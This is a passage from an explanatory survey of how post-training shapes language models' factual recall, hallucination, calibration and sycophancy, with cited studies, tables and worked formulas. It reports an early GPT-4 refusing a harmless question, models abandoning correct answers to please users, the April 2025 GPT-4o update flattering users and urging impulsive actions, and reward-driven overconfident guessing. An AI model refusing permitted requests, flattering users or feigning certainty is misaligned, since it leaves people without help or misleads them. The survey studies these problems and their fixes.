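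*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in much larger models without looking inside them. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the text leading up to each fact. A model "encodes" a fact if, more than half the time, it can complete the passage or answer a question placed after the passage. It "knows" the fact if it can also answer four questions without the passage. Two are in the original direction, such as "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?", and two are in reverse, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

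GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Some of this difference comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. However, when the questions were multiple-choice, the models recognised answers to reverse questions as well as answers to direct ones, even though they were worse at producing the reverse answers themselves. This suggests that at least some of the missing answers were hard to retrieve rather than lost.

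Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons this works even for questions that need no logic. The extra tokens give the model more computation, whatever their content, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. A training method that makes a model write more before it answers can therefore increase the knowledge it shows without teaching it new facts.

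### Training on facts the model doesn't have

SFT can create the opposite problem, in which a model shows more knowledge than it has. If a contractor's example answer includes a fact the model never learned, training makes the model more likely to state it. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches models to make things up.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) tested the idea by varying how many of the question-and-answer examples contained new facts. The models learned the examples with new facts much more slowly than those that agreed with their existing knowledge. Their rate of false answers rose in proportion to the number of new facts they learned, even on questions they should have been able to answer from pretraining. These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced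 Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests a mechanism for the false answers. After a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Reinforcement learning can reinforce mistakes in the model's own text, even though it doesn't give the model example answers to copy. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on factual questions, rewarding only the final answer. If a model's reasoning put Mount Everest in Arizona but its final answer was right, the reward made the entire text more probable, including the mistake.

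Atmakuru and Goyal collected false statements from such rewarded answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one of four options. After the training step that rewarded a falsehood, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For falsehoods from questions outside the training data, the increase was only 0.17 points. The increase was almost the same whether or not the model had taken back the false statement later in its reasoning.

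The effect is modest, and choosing a false statement from a list is different from producing it unprompted. But the falsehoods also became more probable as text, so this is evidence that reinforcement learning can change what can be recovered from a model as well as what it shows. The experiments rewarded correct answers instead of human approval, and the main ones had no KL penalty. The same could happen in RLHF, because the reward model usually scores a whole answer at once and a rater can easily miss a false detail in a good one.

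### Refusals and "I don't know"

A refusal can hide a fact that the model could easily state. In one of OpenAI's examples, an early version of GPT-4 refused a question about where to buy cheap cigarettes, while a later version suggested local tobacco shops and duty-free stores. OpenAI had added rewards for answering harmless requests and for refusing dangerous ones in the right style. The early version had very probably learned that tobacco shops sell cigarettes. OpenAI also acknowledged that adversarial prompts could still extract forbidden content, so the training had suppressed some of that content without removing it.

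"I don't know" is a learned response too, and whether it pays depends on the reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $c$ and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If errors carry no penalty, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. With a penalty of $c = 1$, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with $c = 3$, when it is more than 75% likely. Raters who can't spot a wrong answer reward it too, which effectively makes $c$ negative. That is why "I'm not sure" nearly vanished in the earlier example, where the raters didn't know Australia's capital. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, rewarding an answer that contained a falsehood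 made the model about 7% less likely to abstain when later asked about that falsehood.

Any threshold for discarding answers will hide some facts and let some errors through. Khalil and Mourad's system gave the Gemma 3 27B base model example questions whose answer was "none" and discarded answers that didn't recur often enough. It returned nothing for 89% of the questions that had no answer, but 28% of its empty results were for questions that did have one. The system abstained without assistant training, so a model doesn't need RLHF to learn when its answers are unreliable. Training can add the habit of acting on this without a special prompt.

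That habit depends on some internal sign of what the model has learned about. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found one with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features responded almost exclusively to names the model knew, and others to names it didn't. When the researchers strengthened a "known name" feature during a question about an invented athlete, the model became more likely to make up an answer, so the feature influences the response and isn't just correlated with it.

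*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a knowledge-removal method based on the same kind of feature. Researchers find such features by comparing activations at the last token of familiar names, such as "Harry Potter", with those at the last token of invented names, such as "Jaime Vasquez". They score each feature by how well it separates the two groups.

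SFT could plausibly link this familiarity signal to how the model answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes research finding that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar material was handled in their training examples. The model learns to guess if those examples contain confident claims, and to say it doesn't know if they contain admissions of ignorance. But recognising a person's name is a poor test of whether the model knows a particular fact about them. A model that relied on familiarity alone would tend to invent the birthplace of a famous footballer's grandmother, and might decline to answer an easy question about someone who rarely appeared in its training data.

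## Do the model's probabilities still match how often it is right?

On many kinds of factual questions, a base model's probabilities closely match its accuracy. Instruct models are usually more confident than their accuracy justifies. RLHF probably contributes to this, but the most direct comparisons give mixed results, and some reinforcement learning leaves calibration intact.

The match between a model's probabilities and its accuracy matters for deciding when it should say "I don't know". A model that should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right needs some number that tracks that likelihood.

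### Measuring the mismatch

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into $M$ bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. An invented example with 100 answers:

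| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points | 2.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 15 points | 4.5 |

The last column adds up to 9.5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.095. Confidence is above accuracy in every bin, so this model is overconfident.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every question has an ECE of zero. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ECE also depends on accuracy. A model that reports 100% confidence on every question has an ECE of one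 minus its accuracy, so it can lower its ECE just by getting more answers right.

"Confidence" can mean different numbers. In a multiple-choice question with Canberra as option B, it can mean the probability the model gives the token "B". In an open question, it can mean semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers that have the most common meaning. If 35 of 50 answers name Canberra, in whatever words, semantic confidence is 70%. A user can also ask the model how sure it is. Training shapes the percentage it writes like any other text, so that percentage need not be 70%.

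### Answer letters, from GPT-4 onwards

An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), examined the probabilities models gave to answer letters on multiple-choice questions. It found that large base models were well calibrated, while models trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated.

A year later OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 before and after post-training. The plots cover part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and compare the probability the model gave each of the four answer letters with how often that letter was right. The ECE printed on the plots is 0.007 for the base model and about ten times higher, 0.074, for the post-trained model, though that is still modest compared with some later models. Some of the increase may come from SFT.

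*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a similar test on six pairs of open models. It also tests whether the chat format, which divides a conversation into turns, was the cause. The table gives the ECE on MMLU.

| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
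| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Training caused most of the increase in ECE, adding 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy rose in every pair, so the instruct models' overconfidence didn't come from getting worse at the questions. ECE less than doubled for the larger Llama model but rose nearly sevenfold for the smaller Gemma model, so assistant training doesn't have one fixed effect.

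### Confidence in a meaning

Most answers aren't single letters. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. The largest group's share of the 50 is the model's semantic confidence, and the model counts as right if that group matches the answer key. In most of the mathematics tests, a program extracted the final result from each answer and compared it as a string. For trivia, another language model shortened each answer and then judged which short forms meant the same, so "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as one answer.

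Pretraining scores the prediction of tokens and never refers to meanings, so it isn't obvious that a base model should be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that base models are calibrated because a miscalibrated model's loss could easily be reduced. Suppose that whenever a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the answer's share to 60% and reduce the average loss on those questions by 0.023. Training that minimises loss should already have made such a simple improvement.

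The paper proves more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in its favourite answers exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence in the favourite can lower its loss. The adjustment has the same form as the reweighting in the formula for the RLHF optimum, but its factor corrects miscalibration instead of reflecting what raters like.

A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less frequent, it has to adjust the probabilities of its first token, before the wording of the answer is fixed. This requires an estimate of how likely the model is to end up saying Paris, but not of whether Paris is right. The paper proves that, given such an estimate at each step, a small extra computation is enough to make the adjustment. There are only partial proofs that pretraining finds every easy improvement, so that remains an assumption.

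The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It predicts that they may be poorly calibrated when they reason step by step, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The theory doesn't settle whether models trained with rewards will be calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues checked these predictions in over 650 experiments, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of questions: school mathematics, mostly competition-level mathematics, trivia, and factual questions chosen to be hard. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did as well as large ones. The following errors, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE, are for the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the harder mathematics problems.

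| Style of answer | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.02–0.03 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Full sentence | 0.02–0.03 | 0.49–0.51 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.20–0.23 | 0.10–0.15 |

An error of 0.94 means these models must have got only about 6% of the problems right when they answered in a word or phrase, because overconfidence can't exceed one minus accuracy. The researchers discarded replies in which a model reasoned at length despite the instruction, so the remaining replies may not be typical. Other model families had much smaller errors. For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, the error was at most 0.27 for every style of answer, before and after instruction training.

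With step-by-step reasoning, the base models were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts at each question reached the right answer and the other 20 reached different wrong ones, semantic confidence would be 60%. The most frequent answer would always be right, so accuracy would be 100% and the ECE 0.40. Training that concentrates the attempts on one answer would reduce this kind of error, which may be why the instruct models did better than the base models in the last row.

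In a more direct test of the mechanism, researchers trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. The models were well calibrated where the add-on succeeded. The add-on failed mainly when the models answered step by step, and there they were poorly calibrated.

One comparison tested Mistral-7B as a base model, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better. This suggests that the preference stage harms calibration, as the theory would predict, because SFT minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining. However, the comparison covers only one series of models, trained with DPO rather than RLHF.

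The theory only covers questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, with its popular misconceptions, as a likely exception. A model can be well calibrated over thousands of trivia questions and still be confidently wrong about the few on which most writers are wrong. (Whether a calibrated probability is also a degree of belief is a separate matter.)

### Rewards that favour certainty

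Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, and the answer is A for 70 of them and B for the other 30. Prediction loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% gets an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 per question. A model that always answers A gets 0.70. The reward is therefore highest when the model gives A a probability of 100%, although A is right only 70% of the time.

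A KL penalty limits the effect. If the reference model gives A 70% and A is right 70% of the time, the formula for the optimum gives A 78% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 8 and 29 points. A reward that ignores confidence is enough to produce this gap, even if no rater likes confident wording.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes the same argument in general terms and reports a matching pattern in released models. Confidence tended to stay near zero and then jump to nearly one, rather than rising gradually with accuracy. GLM-4 9B was a partial exception. Its calibration error was only 0.016 to 0.086 on four classification tasks, but 0.315 on trivia, where the researchers asked it whether its own answer was correct.

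Test scoring adds a different incentive, which is to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises the expected score. The same is true of any reward that doesn't penalize errors. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above that threshold.

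This explains why models guess, but not why their probabilities would be wrong. A model that always guesses could still be perfectly calibrated, for example by assigning 20% probability to guesses that are right 20% of the time. Explaining overconfidence also requires something like the preference for certainty in the example with A and B.

### When the model states how sure it is

In RLHF, the reward model may also favour answers that sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with about 3,000 pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected. To each answer they added a line giving a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low.

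Without the extra line, a reward model called ArmoRM picked the preferred answer in 92% of pairs. Given two copies of the same rejected answer, it scored the confident copy higher 87% of the time. When the preferred answer had low confidence and the rejected one high, it picked the preferred answer in only 41% of pairs. The bias was weaker in a DPO model used as a reward model, which favoured the confident copy of a rejected answer 59% of the time. Preference data rarely contain a line like "Confidence: 9", so the reward models may have treated the number as a rating of the answer's quality. That would still be a bias, but it wouldn't show that they favour confident prose.

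It is less clear that the bias reaches the trained model. In one of the few direct tests of RLHF, Leng and colleagues compared two SFT models with the same models after PPO. On a set of common-sense questions, stated confidence became more concentrated at the top of the scale after PPO, and they say that PPO worsens calibration. But the results in their table are mixed. Across six sets of questions, two models and two ways of prompting, the ECE of stated confidence rose in 11 comparisons and fell in 13, and the average fell from 0.378 to 0.362.

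In another version, the researchers kept the ordinary reward model and added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. This time the ECE was higher than the SFT model's in 15 of the 24 comparisons. I read this as modest evidence that the reward model's bias harms calibration when training asks for stated confidence. It is not evidence that every round of RLHF makes stated confidence worse.

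Base models aren't good at stating their confidence either. In the MMLU experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the ECE of stated percentages was 0.17 to 0.52 for base models and 0.41 to 0.71 for instruct models in the chat format. These errors are high partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, so a model could say "80%" four times, whereas letter probabilities must add up to 100%. Even so, a base model whose letter probabilities are well calibrated can evidently be bad at stating its confidence.

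The same study found that instruct models are more confident in an answer presented as their own. The researchers placed an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On average, the stated percentage was 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The difference was 16 points for the probability of the token "true" and 27 points when the model chose from a scale of phrases between "very low" and "very high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the stated percentage was 11 points higher. This contrasts with the better-known tendency of assistants to agree with users.

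The main experiment presented each option as the model's own answer, including ones it would never have chosen. The effect therefore depends on who appears to have given the answer, not on any memory of working it out. A text predictor might behave this way even without RLHF, because people tend to stand by an answer they have just given. The study didn't run this comparison on base models, so it doesn't show whether assistant training causes the effect.

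### Restoring calibration

Presenting the model's answer as the user's lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked the model for its confidence. This method needs no training.

Temperature scaling is almost as simple. Developers choose the temperature that best matches confidence to accuracy on questions with known answers. With two options at 97% and 3%, a temperature of 2.5 changes the probabilities to 80% and 20%. That is the right correction if the model's answers are correct 80% of the time when it gives them a probability of 97%. Kadavath and colleagues found that this same temperature largely corrected the probabilities their RLHF models gave to answer letters on several tests. RLHF had therefore kept much of the information about uncertainty but exaggerated the models' confidence. Temperature scaling can't help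 where that information is gone, because it applies the same correction to every question and never changes which answer ranks first.

Further training can have a larger effect on calibration. Xie and colleagues started from the instruct version of Qwen3-4B, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways, using the same data each time. In classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the label it chose. In the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The table gives averages over seven tasks.

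| Further training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 0.806 | 78.2% |
| SFT | 0.034 | 0.879 | 82.0% |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 | 80.6% |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 | 81.3% |

SFT was clearly best. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the ECE fell with both, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. Only DPO lowered the AUROC. The SFT data covered the same seven tasks, including the question of whether an answer is correct. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can restore calibration on familiar tasks, but not how far this carries over to others.

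The improvement was useful in a test where the model looked up documents for a trivia question only if its confidence was below a threshold. After SFT, looking up 58% of the questions gave 95% of the gain in accuracy from looking up all of them. Before SFT, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a confidence in between.

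Developers can also change the reward. One method from Leng and colleagues retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Another leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - m)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence line, $m$ is a running average of such rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0.5 above average gains 0.4 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.4 if it states 10%. Over the same 24 comparisons, the ECE averaged 0.307 with the retrained reward model and 0.298 with the adjusted score, compared with 0.362 for ordinary PPO. Accuracy stayed about the same.

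The adjusted score has two weaknesses. The bonus grows linearly with $s$, so the best policy is to state 100% for any answer likely to beat the average and 0% for any other, never a value in between such as 70%. The score also compares an answer with other answers' rewards rather than with the truth.

A proper scoring rule avoids the first problem, because the expected score is highest when the model states the true probability. If the model states a probability $s$, the logarithmic rule gives a score of $\log s$ for a right answer and $\log(1-s)$ for a wrong one. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is −0.61 if the model states 70% and −1.39 if it states 99%. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* also uses a reward to train calibrated probabilities, and the model abstains when its probability falls below a threshold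 that the user sets. On a set of competition mathematics problems, abstaining raised the logarithm of a 4-billion-parameter model's ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5.

Even training with a proper scoring rule can fail to calibrate a model if the algorithm is wrong. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a particular gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. The model stated a probability from 1% to 99%, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true probabilities.

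| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

All four algorithms used the same reward and reached about the same accuracy. GRPO draws several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide. Dividing by the standard deviation caused the overconfidence. In the simulation, GRPO pushed every prediction to the lowest or highest value available.

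For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model gives a group of two answers, one stating 70% and the other 80%. If the event happens, the 80% answer scores 0.13 more, and if it doesn't, 0.41 less. On average it scores 0.03 less, so training should favour 70%. But dividing by the spread makes every gap between the two scores count the same, whatever its size. The 80% answer scores higher seven times out of ten, so training now favours it. By the same reasoning, training then favours 90% over 80%.

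Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to destroy calibration, and whether it does can depend on a detail of the algorithm. But PPO did well here with a reward that compared each stated probability with a real outcome. Ordinary RLHF takes its reward from a model of human preferences, which makes no such comparison, so changing the algorithm alone wouldn't be enough to make an assistant calibrated.

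## What happens when people reward answers that are not true?

The reward in RLHF depends on which answers raters prefer, and raters sometimes prefer a false one. If false answers of some kind regularly get higher rewards than true ones, training makes them more common. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But human feedback can also make a model more truthful, especially when raters can check whether an answer is right.

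### When agreement earns more than correction

Suppose a user writes that the capital of Australia must be Sydney and asks the model to confirm it. The numbers in this example are invented. The reference model agrees in 40% of its answers and disagrees in 60%. Agreeing answers get a reward of 1.5 and disagreeing answers get 1.0, which means raters would choose the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons.

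The RLHF optimum multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.5, the products are 0.40 × e³ = 8.03 for agreeing and 0.60 × e² = 4.43 for disagreeing, so the trained model agrees 8.03/12.47 = 64% of the time. With β = 0.1, it agrees 99% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule. Let $p$ be the reference model's share of agreeing answers, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and disagreeing answers. At the optimum, the share of agreeing answers changes by

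$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

In the example, this is 0.24 × 12.70/12.47 = 0.24, the rise from 40% to 64%. The formula has no term for truth, so truth matters only if it affects the rewards or what the reference model tends to write.

Shapira and colleagues point out that $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference model hardly ever endorses the false claim, so training has little to amplify. But the increase stays small only when the penalty is strong. If the reference model endorsed the claim 1% of the time, the same rewards would raise this to 2.7% at β = 0.5 but to 60% at β = 0.1.

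A few very appealing answers can also increase sycophancy when the penalty is weak, even if agreeing answers have a lower average reward than disagreeing ones. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0.5 and the rest have 3.0. Agreeing answers then average 0.75, compared with 1.0 for disagreeing ones. If 40% of answers agree before training, that share falls slightly to 39% with a strong penalty (β = 2) but rises to 79% with a weaker one (β = 0.5).

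### How much do raters favour agreement?

An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even hesitantly, accuracy fell by up to 27%. In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and switched to India when the user doubted it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged this way.

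All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in human preference data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data for 23 features, then used a statistical model to predict from these labels which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and being truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

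Agreeing with a user is not a fault when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge the users' claims as well as the answers. They compared three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data, crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment collects the choices of annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

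| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and some of it is justified because the user is right. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most where the user was wrong about a moral question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the misconception. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with this, although the datasets also differ in their topics and instructions. Even rewarding justified agreement could cause problems, because a model trained mostly on valid claims might learn to agree in general.

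AI judges can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with 20 such sets of criteria, and with 20 that rewarded the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The difference is small, even though the researchers had picked the 20 values because they were likely to produce one. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

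### Which stage makes a model sycophantic?

A bias in the ratings doesn't prove that the ratings caused the behaviour. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from each training stage of three open models. Three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user argued against it, how often it sided with the user's stated opinion when offered two options, and how often it protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice. The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

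| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
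| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised four of the nine scores by an average of 4.2 points, lowered four and left one unchanged. Most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT. The largest increase after SFT was OLMo 3's rise from 81.8% to 93.5% on opinions, which happened in the RLVR stage, after preference training.

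By contrast, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled with DPO. Yang and colleagues' scores for this model after SFT were all above 60%, too high to double, so the two studies must be measuring different behaviour. The DPO study also trained 15 models on pairs in which one model had written the preferred answers and another the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the model behind the preferred answers was relative to the other, the more sycophantic the trained model became. DPO can evidently pass on sycophancy that no rater meant to reward.

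Neither study tests RLHF with human raters and a separate reward model. The closest evidence comes from Claude 2. Anthropic trained its preference model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, though the model was already sycophantic before this stage. When they used the same preference model to pick the best of 32 answers from another model, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. Shapira and colleagues found more sycophancy in a model trained with PPO than in its SFT version.

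Counting changed answers can also mislead, because a model that rarely changes its answer may just have been very sure of it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate influence from firmness using the probabilities of answer letters. Firmness is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's own answer and the suggested one, and the "push" is how much a suggestion $s$ reduces it:

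$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(\text{own})}{p_0(\text{suggested})} - \log\frac{p(\text{own}\mid s)}{p(\text{suggested}\mid s)}$$

For example, suppose a model gives Canberra 80% and Sydney 10%, and the sentence "I think the answer is Sydney" changes these to 55% and 35%. Canberra's lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities, shrinks from 2.08 to 0.45. That is a push of 1.63, but Canberra remains the more likely answer. A model that started with Canberra at 98% and Sydney at 1% would keep its answer even if the push were more than twice as large.

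Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable person. A good text predictor should behave this way, because professors' answers are usually right. When the user merely objected, base models mostly kept their answers, while every later checkpoint, including those with only SFT, gave them up more often. Yang and colleagues' base models gave up far more answers, but they faced a series of increasingly strong arguments and answered in free text.

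### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic when OpenAI updated its underlying model, GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

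The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small change in how the rewards are weighted can have this effect. Suppose the main reward favours correction by 0.5 and user ratings favour agreement by 1.5. Correction earns 0.1 more overall if user ratings have 20% of the weight, but agreement earns 0.1 more if they have 30%. If the reference model agrees 40% of the time and β = 0.05, raising the weight from 20% to 30% moves the optimal rate of agreement from 8% to 83%.

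OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the added reward. The users who tried the update liked it, and no test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report the effect of each change separately, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

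OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that putting a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so commercial training doesn't always produce a very sycophantic assistant.

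### Claims that stop following the model's own estimates

A model can also please people who have expressed no opinion, by telling them good news. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied this using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to its truth. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

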